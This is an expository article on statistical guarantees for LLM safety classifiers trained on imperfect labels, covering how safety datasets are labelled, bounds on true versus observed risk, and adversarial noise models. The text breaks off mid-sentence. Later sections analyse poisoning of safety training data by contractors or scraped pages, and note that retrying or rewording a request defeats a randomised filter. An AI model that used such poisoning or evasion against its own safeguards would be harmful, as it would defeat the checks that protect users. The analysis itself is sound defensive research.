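# Generalisation guarantees for safety classifiers trained on imperfect labels

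## Safety classifiers, their labels and what a guarantee says

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or behaviour as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants and software agents, use these classifiers alongside the main model. One may check the user's prompt, another the model's response, and a third the actions an agent proposes, such as running a command or sending a payment. When a classifier returns "harmful", the software blocks the item or sends it for closer review. A classifier can wrongly flag something acceptable (a false alarm) or let something harmful through. Its missed-harm rate is the share of truly harmful items that it lets through.

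Safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, and some of the labels are wrong. Statistical learning theory offers bounds on how often a trained classifier will err on new items, but in the standard theory an "error" is a disagreement with the recorded label. A classifier could therefore have a low guaranteed error rate and still repeat every mistake of the people or models that labelled its training data. The usefulness of the bound depends on where the labels came from and how they go wrong.

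### How safety labels are made

One way to get labels is to ask people and count their votes. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers judge question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. A pair counts as safe only if the annotators find no risk in any of the 14 categories. Each pair received 3.34 judgements on average in the larger of the two releases, but only one in the smaller.

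For *Aegis2.0*, an NVIDIA data set, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had at least three of their 12 annotators label each item and took the majority vote. The annotators judged whole conversations, and each conversation's label also became its prompt's label, so an innocent question that drew a harmful answer would be labelled unsafe. If the annotators voted a conversation unsafe, a "jury" of three LLMs judged the response separately, since the model might have refused a bad request. The team chose the three LLMs partly by how well their verdicts correlated with those of WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, so the response labels may contain some of WildGuard's errors.

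A strong LLM that applies a written policy can label far more items than a crowd. Qwen3Guard, a family of open classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen Team, was trained mostly on labels produced this way. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the training set holds over 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. For the unlabelled samples, the team wrote annotation instructions, had several Qwen models apply them and combined the outputs by vote. These labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a small human-annotated set. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that are flagged.) The team acknowledges that noise remained in the labels, and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct some of it before the final training run.

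Relabelling of this kind often starts from public data with even cruder labels. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) audited the data sets they collected for an enterprise guardrail and found that many labels reflected keywords rather than context. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reassess every item, checked samples of the results by hand, and changed about a fifth of the labels.

With synthetic data, the label is chosen first and the text is generated to match it. The best-known case is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining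 how to purify restricted chemicals. An LLM without harmlessness training then wrote queries for each category, together with harmful and harmless outputs, and a second model filtered out accidental refusals. The team added translations, paraphrases and jailbreak-wrapped versions of these examples, keeping the original labels on the assumption that the changes preserve meaning. Nobody has to judge the finished text, but this means labels can be wrong. If the generator was supposed to write a dangerous protocol and produced vague nonsense, the example keeps its "harmful" label unless a filter catches it.

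The current version of the system still uses this pipeline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attaches one binary label to each prompt-response exchange, although its classifiers must score a response while it is still being generated. A harmless opening sentence in a harmful exchange is therefore labelled harmful, and the team adjusted the training of the classifiers that use the least compute so that they could score such openings as harmless.

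Classifiers for agents also rely on synthetic data. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a generator that writes whole sequences of tool calls and labels each action. The safe and unsafe branches are identical up to a chosen point of risk. The data pipeline in *RePolicy* (2026) also produces safe and unsafe agent runs, and it filters out safety labels that the run does not support, which suggests that generated labels do not always match the generated behaviour.

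### What makes a label true

Calling a label wrong assumes there is a right one, and careful people disagree about what is harmful. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes a data set might have. Descriptive annotation surveys what people believe, so disagreement is part of the finding and there is no single true label. Prescriptive annotation asks annotators to apply one stated standard, so disagreement means either that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

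Their experiment suggests that detailed written guidelines can remove much of the disagreement between annotators, but that a short definition does not help. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all three marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group that went by personal feeling agreed on 73.9% of judgements on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The group given only a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 72.5% and 0.15. The group with detailed guidelines reached 93.7% and 0.78.

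Annotators will still disagree on some cases under any guideline, because no guideline can cover every case. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) gives the example of criminal law, where experts may differ even though the criteria are as strict as they get. Several developers have responded by adding a third label. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators choose "Needs Caution". The Qwen Team trained a lenient and a strict model on each half of its data, applied them to the other half and marked as "controversial" whatever the two models classified differently. *DT-Guard* (2026) labels an item "Borderline" when the vote splits two to one, whereas a majority rule would label it "safe" or "unsafe". The same three votes can therefore produce different labels in different data sets, even if no one has made a mistake.

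The choice of standard can change a classifier's test score by more than 12 points. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores an F1 of 90.8 on the prompts of the Aegis benchmark when controversial items count as unsafe, and 76.3 when they count as safe. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark the order reverses, with 68.3 when they count as unsafe and 80.7 when they count as safe. Only the treatment of controversial items differs between the two settings. The Qwen Team interprets this as a conflict between the policies behind the benchmarks, which seems right, and counting the gap as label error would be misleading.

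The true label of an item, written z, is the verdict that the policy gives when someone applies it correctly. People can think the policy unwise and still agree on z. If the developer rewrites the policy, z changes for some items, and their old labels, if right before, become wrong. If the policy doesn't settle a case, z is undefined until the policy's owner rules on it. Any borderline class also has to be assigned to one side or the other before anyone can count errors. In practice nobody observes z directly, so evaluators usually use an audit sample instead, which is a random subset of items that reviewers relabel carefully enough for the new labels to be treated as true.

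### Two risks

The label in the data is the observed label, y. It may or may not equal z. For a classifier h and a new item x drawn at random, three probabilities matter:

- the true risk, R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ z], the chance that the classifier disagrees with the true label;
- the observed risk, R′(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], the chance that it disagrees with the observed label;
- the label-error rate, η = P[y ≠ z], the chance that the observed label is wrong.

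Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of prompts are truly harmful and half of those put the request inside a piece of fiction. The labeller marks all of these fictional requests acceptable and labels everything else correctly, so η is 5%. A classifier that copies the labeller perfectly has an observed risk of zero, but its true risk is 5% and its missed-harm rate is 50%. On a test set from the same labeller, it would still look better than a classifier that follows the policy perfectly, which has a true risk of zero but an observed risk of 5%.

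### The form of a guarantee

Most generalisation bounds share one shape. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a sample of n labelled items,

R′(h) ≤ (error of h on the sample) + (penalty),

where the penalty shrinks as n grows and rises as one asks for more confidence, that is, for a smaller δ. The simplest case is a single classifier that someone fixed before looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a penalty of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). At 95% confidence this is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 items and 1.2 points for 10,000.

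The risk of a trained classifier is harder to bound, because training picked the classifier for doing well on this same sample. The penalty has to cover every classifier that training might have picked. With K candidates, ln(K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and a million candidates on 10,000 items give a penalty of 2.9 points, which is still modest. But a network with eight billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, which makes the penalty far greater than 1. Since risk can't exceed 1, the bound then excludes nothing. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by using a penalty that grows with the learned classifier's distance from a prior fixed before the data were seen. A certificate is the number that such a bound gives for one classifier and one data set at a stated confidence.

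*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, specifies that in the phrase "with probability 1 − δ", the probability is over the random choice of the sample. If a hundred teams each draw their own sample from the same source, train a classifier and compute a certificate at δ = 0.05, on average at most five of them will get a certificate that is too low. A team with such a certificate cannot tell from its own data that it is too low. The 95% is a property of the procedure, and differs from the chance that the classifier handles the next prompt correctly, which is 1 − R(h) and is over the draw of a new item.

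The same notes define learning for data that some classifier in the class fits without error. Wrong labels usually make such a fit impossible, and an agnostic bound does not require one. The formula still does not include z, so the bound concerns whatever labels the sample contains. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes certificates for working safety classifiers. It posits a ground-truth function and assumes that every label in the sample equals that function's value, which makes η zero and R equal to R′. If the labels come from crowdworkers, the bound is on the classifier's disagreement with crowdworkers.

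### Three kinds of label noise

Getting from R′ to R requires an account of how y differs from z, and theorists have mostly used three such accounts. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) writes ρ₊(x) for the probability that a truly positive item x (here, a harmful one) is labelled negative, and ρ₋(x) for the probability that a truly negative item x is labelled positive.

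Under uniform noise, both are the same constant. If an annotator presses the wrong one of two keys 2% of the time, regardless of what is on the screen, the resulting noise is uniform.

Under class-conditional noise, harmful and acceptable items can have different constant error rates. The 14-category rule of Ji and colleagues would tend to create such a difference, because a tick in any one category makes a pair unsafe. As an invented example, if an annotator gets each category wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a harmless pair has a 13% chance of being labelled unsafe. A pair that is harmful in only one category gets the wrong label less than 1% of the time, since the annotator would have to miss that category and tick none of the others.

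Input-dependent noise lets the probabilities vary with the item. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a chatbot tells a user how to reach the dark web and adds a caution beginning "I must remind you that". The reply is toxic according to the paper's ground truth, but a model that has learned to associate the phrase with harmless replies classifies it as non-toxic. If such a model did the labelling, it would mislabel every reply of this type and perhaps nothing else. In this extreme case, ρ₊(x) = 1 for some items, which violates a condition that the theory commonly needs, that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is below 1 for every x. More labels from the same source would repeat the error.

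Terms vary between papers. Uniform noise is also called *symmetric*, and input-dependent noise is also called *instance-dependent*, as in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that no three-way division of label noise is universally accepted. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most robust training methods assumed noise independent of the item, because noise that depends on the item is hard to model. That assumption suits safety data poorly, because keyword tags and LLM labellers make errors on recognisable kinds of text.

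### Four assumptions

Getting from a sample of imperfect labels to a claim about true risk in use typically involves some or all of these assumptions:

- Label errors are independent of the item, so that among items with the same true label each is equally likely to carry a wrong one.
- Annotators err independently of each other, which is what makes a vote of three better than one opinion, and which Cheng and colleagues doubt for labellers as closely related as GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.
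- Examples are independent of each other and of the prior, though the Qwen Team, for one, translated its samples into 15 further languages, and a prompt and its translation are hardly two separate draws.
- Deployment draws its items from the same distribution as the data, which for Lamb and colleagues means that the guarded model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt, and the mix of prompts it receives, all stay as they were at certification.

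## Bounds that assume nothing about the label errors

A bound on true risk can hold whether the label errors are random, systematic or planted by an attacker. All it requires about the errors is their rate, η. However, the bound includes an extra term that more data cannot reduce.

### From observed risk to true risk

When there are only two possible labels, a classifier that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. For a new item, consider two events: the classifier disagrees with the observed label, and the observed label is wrong. If neither happens, the classifier is right. If exactly one happens, it is wrong. If both happen, the two disagreements cancel and it is right again. The true risk is therefore the probability that exactly one of the events happens:

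R(h) = R′(h) + η − 2 · P[h(x) ≠ y and y ≠ z].

The sum R′ + η counts every item where both events happen twice, and such items should not count at all, which is why the last term has a factor of two. Leaving that term out gives a bound that requires no knowledge of where the errors fall:

R(h) ≤ R′(h) + η.

The two sides are equal exactly when the last term is zero, which means that the classifier repeats every wrong label. The overlap between the two events can't be larger than either event, so R(h) is at least |R′(h) − η|.

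These limits can be far apart. If R′ and η are both 5%, the true risk may lie anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is zero if the classifier disagrees only with wrong labels, as a classifier that follows the policy perfectly does. It is 10% if the classifier copies every wrong label and makes an equal number of mistakes on correctly labelled examples. Both classifiers get the same score on a test set with these labels.

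With a third label, such as "controversial", the cancellation can fail, because a classifier may disagree with a wrong observed label and choose another wrong one. The inequality still holds, because a classifier that misses the true label either disagrees with the observed label or agrees with it when it is wrong.

The condition that a classifier repeat every wrong label applies to new items, so fitting the wrong labels in the training set is not enough to meet it. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight equally likely points, where the label has a 25% chance of being flipped each time a point is drawn. A classifier that perfectly fits eight training items, one for each point, learns two wrong labels and has a true risk of 25%. Its observed risk on new draws is 37.5%, because the flips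 land elsewhere. With 32 training items, the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones at every point, so the classifier that agrees with the most labels has a true risk of zero and an observed risk of 25%.

The extra data helped because the flips were random. If the labeller had always mislabelled the same two points, collecting 32 items, or even 32 million, would only have repeated the mistakes. The bound R′ + η can be tight only when the label errors can be predicted from the items themselves, as when a labelling model fails on one recognisable kind of text.

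The formula requires a value for η, which we cannot determine from the observed labels alone. η can be large. If all the labels that Avinash and colleagues changed were wrong, η was at least about 20% in their original data, and a classifier that matched those labels perfectly could have a true risk of 20% or more.

### What more data buys

Agnostic learning asks the learner only to do nearly as well as the best classifier in some class. For a finite class, the penalty follows from Hoeffding's inequality in two steps. For one fixed classifier, the chance that its error on n items understates its observed risk by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). For K classifiers, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most K times as large. Setting K · exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the penalty. Adding η turns the bound into a statement about the truth. With probability at least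 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ (error on the sample) + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) + η.

Most classes are infinite, and for these the standard measure of size is the VC dimension, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. A linear rule on 1,000 numerical features, for example, has a VC dimension of 1,001. Chen and colleagues state a bound of this kind for samples with wrong labels, and with η added it becomes

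R(h) ≤ (error on the sample) + √(8 · (d · (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n) + η.

The table gives the penalties in percentage points at 95% confidence, for a label-error rate of 5%.

| Labelled items | Penalty, a million candidates | Penalty, VC dimension 1,000 | Label-error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 | over 100 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 71 | 5 |
| 1 million | 0.3 | 26 | 5 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.3 | 5 |
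| 100 million | 0.03 | 3.3 | 5 |

For the finite class, the label-error term already exceeds the penalty at 10,000 items. Beyond that point, a developer can improve the guarantee more by correcting labels than by collecting more of them. For the VC class, the penalty remains the larger term up to much larger sample sizes, partly because the constants in the formula are larger than they need to be.

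Theorists usually ask instead how many items a learner needs to come within ε of the best observed risk in the class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the answer as of the order of (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε². Empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample, needs only this many. Halving ε takes about four times the data.

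A sharper result shows how the kind of label error affects the speed of learning. Write L* for the lowest observed risk in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner whose observed risk is at most

L* + C · ( √(L* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The constant C in the proof is 700 million, so for d = 1,000 the bound guarantees nothing until the sample exceeds 700 billion items. The rates are still useful, though. If labels flip at random with probability η < 1/2, every classifier has an observed risk of at least η, so L* is at least η and the slower square-root term dominates. If the errors follow a pattern and some classifier in the class can reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, L* is zero and only the faster term remains.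 Going by these rates, a learner learns to copy a consistent labeller, mistakes included, faster than it finds the best classifier when the mistakes are random.

An LLM labeller that always gives the same verdict on the same text follows a fixed rule, but a small classifier may be unable to express that rule. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learning from such rules in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, if the class of classifiers has finite diameter, and as 1/ε² if the diameter is infinite. The diameter is the largest number of items on which two classifiers in the class can disagree. Two linear classifiers can disagree on infinitely many texts, so the 1/ε² rate probably applies to safety classifiers. The paper also treats the fixed rule as the ground truth, whereas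 an LLM labeller's rule produces y, which can still differ from z.

A learner can also lose more than η relative to a good classifier that it could have chosen. Suppose that the class contains a classifier with true risk r. Its observed risk is at most r + η, because wrong labels can make it look worse than it is. A learner that comes within ε of the best observed risk therefore ends with an observed risk of at most r + η + ε. Converting this back to true risk adds η again, because wrong labels can make the chosen classifier look better than it is:

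R(h) ≤ r + 2η + ε.

### When harm is rare

For a safety classifier, overall risk can be a poor summary, since most traffic is harmless. The missed-harm rate needs its own bound. Write π for the base rate of harm, the probability that a new item is truly harmful. The harmful items that the classifier passes are of two kinds: those with the label "harmful" and those with the label "acceptable". The probability of the former is at most the probability that the classifier passes an item labelled harmful. The probability of the latter is at most the probability that a harmful item carries the label "acceptable", whatever the classifier does with it. Hence

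missed-harm rate ≤ ( P[passed and labelled harmful] + P[labelled acceptable and harmful] ) / π.

Anyone with labelled data can estimate the first probability. The second depends on the labelling process, so a better classifier cannot reduce it. Dividing by π makes both terms larger.

Suppose that 1% of items are harmful and 0.5% of all labels are wrong, and that every wrong label marks a harmful item as acceptable. Out of a million items, 10,000 are harmful and 5,000 of those are labelled acceptable. A classifier that matches the labels perfectly passes all 5,000, so it misses half of the harmful items even though its true risk is 0.5%. If the 5,000 errors were instead acceptable items labelled harmful, the classifier would catch every harmful item and block about 0.5% of acceptable ones.

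An overall label-error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the labellers missed, unless it is well below the base rate of harmful items. If 1% of items are harmful, 99% of the labels could be correct even if the labellers marked every harmful item acceptable. A developer needs to know how many harmful items the labellers missed, but a random check of a few hundred labels will include only a handful of harmful items to estimate this from.

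The small base rate also magnifies the sampling penalty. To keep the penalty's contribution to the missed-harm rate below 5 points when π is 1%, the first probability in the bound needs a margin of 0.05 points. For a single fixed classifier at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about six million items. With a bound designed for rare events, a random sample of about 6,000 items is enough if the classifier passes none of those labelled harmful. The two rates in the result of Mathiasen and colleagues differ in the same way. Neither sample would reduce the 50 points that come from the labels in the example above.

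### Errors that an adversary chooses

The additive bound also covers deliberate errors, but it doesn't establish whether a better learner could avoid their effects. For two kinds of adversary, learning theorists have proved that no learner can guarantee an error below a certain level. In both models, the learner's error is how often it disagrees with the truth, and η is the share of training examples that the adversary corrupts.

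In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analysed a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each time the learner draws an example, with probability 1 − η it receives a correctly labelled example from the true distribution. Otherwise, an adversary supplies any item with either label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true classification, the distribution of the items and the internal state of the learning algorithm. It cannot choose which draws it controls or alter the examples from the other draws.

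Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if

η < ε / (1 + ε).

The limit holds for any amount of data and computation, and for any class that meets a very weak condition. They interpret this to mean that 90% accuracy requires fewer than about 10% of the examples to be bad. They measure error separately on positive and negative items, so for a safety classifier ε caps both the missed-harm rate and the false-alarm rate.

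The proof constructs two policies that the learner cannot tell apart. They differ only on prompts about lock-picking and prompts about fireworks. Policy A forbids the lock-picking prompts and permits the fireworks prompts, and policy B does the reverse. Under either policy, the forbidden kind makes up a share ε of all harmful prompts, and the permitted kind makes up a share ε of all acceptable ones. If policy A is true, the adversary uses its turns to insert fireworks prompts labelled harmful and lock-picking prompts labelled acceptable. Among the examples labelled harmful, lock-picking then appears with frequency (1 − η)ε and fireworks with frequency η. If policy B is true, the adversary does the opposite and the two frequencies swap. The frequencies are equal when η = (1 − η)ε, or η = ε/(1 + ε). The data then look identical under both policies, so any learner does badly under one of them.

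Learning is possible when η is below the limit, but it takes more examples as η approaches the limit. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues showed in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between η and the limit. If ε is 10% and Δ is 0.1 percentage points, the first term alone is 100,000.

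A learner that trains only on positive examples, such as known attacks, tolerates a far lower rate of bad examples. For a class of VC dimension d, Kearns and Li's limit on that rate falls below ε/(d − 1) if the learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/d. With d = 101 and ε = 10%, one bad example in a thousand rules out a guarantee.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, gave the adversary more power. It sees the entire clean sample, then replaces examples of its choice with any others. The only restriction is on the number it may change, which follows a binomial distribution and averages a share η of the sample. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class. For any target error above 2η, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any class of finite VC dimension, though the algorithm may be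 slow.

The factor of two comes from the freedom to choose which examples to change. Suppose that one prompt accounts for 2% of traffic and that every honest copy carries the same label. An adversary who may change 1% of the sample can relabel half of the copies. The labels are then evenly split, and the same attack would produce the same split if the opposite label were the true one. A classifier has to give the prompt a single verdict, and it errs on 2% of traffic if that verdict is wrong. An adversary who controls only randomly selected examples would have to insert nearly as many contradictory copies as there are honest ones, which takes almost 2% of the sample.

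A limit of 2η is severe when harm is rare. If 1% of examples are harmful and a nasty adversary can corrupt 0.5% of the training data, no learner can guarantee an error below 1%, which is the error of a classifier that passes everything.

### Which adversary resembles poisoned safety data

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that both models describe data poisoning. The models fit attackers with different access to the data. Malicious noise fits an attacker who controls some of the examples but cannot edit the rest, such as someone who submits false user reports or publishes web pages that a developer later scrapes. Nasty noise fits someone with access to the assembled data set, such as a labelling contractor or an intruder, who can read all of it and change the examples that matter most.

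A compromised labelling model falls in between. It has access to every text but changes only labels, using a rule fixed in advance. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, calls this agnostic noise. The adversary chooses a function that differs from the truth on at most a share η of items, and that function supplies the labels. Despite this restriction, the limit is still 2η for a learner that must give each item a fixed verdict. Of the three kinds of noise, agnostic noise most closely matches safety data labelled by an LLM. The definition also covers a model that mislabels one kind of text by accident.

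The extra harm an attacker can do by choosing which examples to corrupt also depends on what the learner can compute in reasonable time. Blanc and colleagues found little difference if the learner must cope with any distribution of items. In that case, an efficient method that reaches error ε under malicious noise can be converted into one that reaches roughly ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily large, on a standard cryptographic assumption. It shrinks to a factor of two in the tolerable noise rate for learners that ignore contradictions. Adding two copies of an item with opposite labels would not change such a learner's result. The finding gives some reassurance about simple training methods, though the examples that separate the two noise models are artificial cryptographic constructions.

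Blanc shows that the limit of 2η applies only to classifiers that return a fixed verdict for each item, although Bshouty and colleagues wrote that "no algorithm" could beat it. In the example of the prompt with evenly split labels, a classifier that flags the prompt half the time errs on 1% of traffic, whichever label is true. Blanc constructs learners that randomise their verdicts in this way to reach an error close to η under agnostic noise and 1.5η under nasty noise. The error under nasty noise falls to η if the learner also has a large enough uncorrupted sample of unlabelled items, which a company with its own traffic logs might well have. Under malicious noise, randomising halves the best achievable error, which is η/(1 − η) for fixed verdicts.

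The improvement is less useful for a safety filter than it appears, because an attacker can try again. If the filter makes a new random choice each time and blocks a request half the time, at least one of three attempts succeeds with a probability of 87.5%. The filter could instead make one random choice for each text and reuse it whenever that text appears. Blanc proves that this kind of rounding reduces accuracy only slightly when no single item makes up a noticeable share of the traffic. Repeating a blocked request word for word would then fail, but a reworded request is a new text and gets a new random choice.

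## Bounds that model how the labels go wrong

The additive bound R′ + η allows for a classifier that repeats every wrong label. If the errors are random, no classifier can do that on new items. A developer who knows the error rate can then subtract it from the observed risk instead of adding it, which gives a much lower bound. This requires an assumption about where the errors fall, and the result can be badly wrong if that assumption fails.

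### Uniform noise

Under uniform noise, a classifier can disagree with the observed label of a new item in two ways. Either it is wrong and the label is right, which has probability R(1 − η), or it is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − R)η. Adding the two gives

R′ = η + (1 − 2η)R, and therefore R = (R′ − η) / (1 − 2η).

If η is 10% and the observed risk is 12%, the true risk is 2.5%. The additive bound would allow anything up to 22%.

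Multiplying the probabilities is valid because a fresh flip is independent of the classifier's mistakes. The flips in the training labels may not be, since a large network may have memorised them, so R′ has to come from held-out items or from a generalisation bound. An impossible result from the formula can also reveal a false assumption. If the observed risk were 6% and η were 10%, the formula would give a true risk of −5%. Sampling error aside, either η is lower than the developer thinks or the classifier can predict some of the label errors, which it could not do if the noise were uniform.

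The additive bound is safe with an upper limit on η, but a guarantee from the new formula needs a lower limit, because a larger η makes the true risk look smaller when R′ is below one half. With the figures above, a developer who overestimates η as 12% will conclude that the classifier is perfect.

Random errors also slow learning down. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed a learner that must find the correct rule among N candidates and simply picks the one with the fewest disagreements. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η. A rule with a true risk of ε or more disagrees at a rate of at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The learner needs enough examples to tell these two rates apart, and the gap between them closes as η approaches one half, where the labels carry no information at all. With Hoeffding's inequality, their argument gives a sufficient sample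 size of

2 · ln(2N/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²).

A learner that doesn't know η can use any upper limit below one half in its place.

This count is larger than necessary when the noise is low. We can get a smaller one by comparing each bad rule with the correct rule only on the items where the two differ. Chernoff's inequality then gives ln(N/δ) / (ε · (√(1 − η) − √η)²), which at η = 0 equals the figure Angluin and Laird quote for clean labels. The table shows both counts for a million candidates, a target risk of 5% and 95% confidence.

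| Label-error rate | Examples needed, Hoeffding | Examples needed, Chernoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 340 |
| 10% | 21,900 | 840 |
| 30% | 87,500 | 4,000 |
| 45% | 1.4 million | 67,000 |

Both counts grow as 1/(1 − 2η)² as η approaches one half. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the sharper kind of result to infinite classes, where on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and Δ is the distance between the noise rate and one half. The agnostic bounds scale as 1/ε² because they also cover errors that never average out.

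These bounds give the number of examples needed, but the computation may still be infeasible. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is intractable in general, though they gave an efficient method for one family of logical formulas.

### Different rates for missed harms and false alarms

Labellers usually miss harms and raise false alarms at different rates. The class-conditional noise model gives each error its own constant rate, ρ₊ for missed harms and ρ₋ for false alarms. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to train on such labels as if they were clean, provided that both rates are known and sum to less than 1.

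Training minimises a loss ℓ(t, y), which scores the classifier's output t against a label y. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with a corrected loss. For an item labelled harmful, this is

[(1 − ρ₋) · ℓ(t, harmful) − ρ₊ · ℓ(t, acceptable)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

and for an item labelled acceptable it is

[(1 − ρ₊) · ℓ(t, acceptable) − ρ₋ · ℓ(t, harmful)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

These weights come from requiring that the corrected loss, averaged over the possible flips, equal the ordinary loss on the true label. To check this numerically, let ρ₊ be 30% and ρ₋ be 10%, and let the ordinary loss be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.

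| Verdict | Loss if labelled harmful | Loss if labelled acceptable | Average if truly harmful | Average if truly acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1.50 | −0.17 | 0.7 × 1.50 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 | 0.1 × 1.50 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 |
| Flag | −0.50 | 1.17 | −0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0 | −0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 1.17 = 1 |

Some entries of the corrected loss are negative, even though the ordinary loss never is. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) also notes this oddity. Under uniform noise, the corrected loss is (ℓ − η)/(1 − 2η), which is the inversion formula applied to each item.

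The corrected values spread over a range of 2 instead of 1, so averages settle more slowly. Natarajan and colleagues' bound reflects this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that minimises the corrected loss on the sample satisfies

true loss ≤ (lowest true loss in the class) + 4 · L_ρ · 𝓡 + 2√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. L_ρ is at most 2L/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), where L bounds how fast the ordinary loss changes with the classifier's output. In the example, L_ρ is 2L, so the complexity term is twice what it would be with clean labels, and offsetting that takes about four times as much data. The last term as printed looks too small. The inequality used to derive it scales with the range of the loss, so the term should grow by a similar factor.

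On small data sets, accuracy can fall sharply as label noise increases, even with a corrected loss. Natarajan and colleagues trained with a corrected logistic loss on 270 records of heart patients. With 20% of labels flipped in each class, accuracy against the clean labels was 83%. With 40% flipped, it was 57%, just above the 56% from always predicting the larger class. On an easier synthetic problem, where a straight line separates the classes, accuracy was still 98.5% with 40% of labels flipped.

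### When the rates are slightly wrong

Averaging the corrected loss over new items gives a version of the inversion formula for class-conditional noise:

R = (R′ − ρ₋ · P[passed] − ρ₊ · P[flagged]) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The same algebra gives the missed-harm rate:

missed-harm rate = (P[passed and labelled harmful] − ρ₋ · P[passed]) / (P[labelled harmful] − ρ₋).

The second formula doesn't contain ρ₊. If labellers miss harms at random, the harms they catch are a fair sample of all harms, so the classifier's performance on those is enough to estimate its missed-harm rate. This is also where a wrong assumption about the labels causes the largest error. Suppose a classifier copies the labeller from the first section, who marks every fictional request acceptable. No acceptable item is labelled "harmful", so ρ₋ is zero, and the classifier passes nothing that the labeller marked harmful. The formula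 therefore gives a missed-harm rate of zero, although the true rate is 50%.

Even if the noise is class-conditional, the results depend heavily on the noise rates. Suppose that 10% of items are harmful, that ρ₊ is 30% and ρ₋ is 2%, and that a classifier misses 10% of harmful items and flags 1% of acceptable ones. Its true risk is 1.9% and its observed risk is 6.1%. The table shows what a developer with unlimited data would conclude under different assumptions.

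| Assumed ρ₊ | Assumed ρ₋ | Estimated true risk | Estimated missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 2% (correct) | 1.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 1% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.6% | below zero |
| 20% | 2% | 2.9% | 10% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.5% | 10% |

An error of one point in ρ₋ matters about as much for the true risk as an error of ten points in ρ₊, because most items are acceptable and ρ₋ applies to all of them. In general, a developer who assumes rates r₊ and r₋ must add

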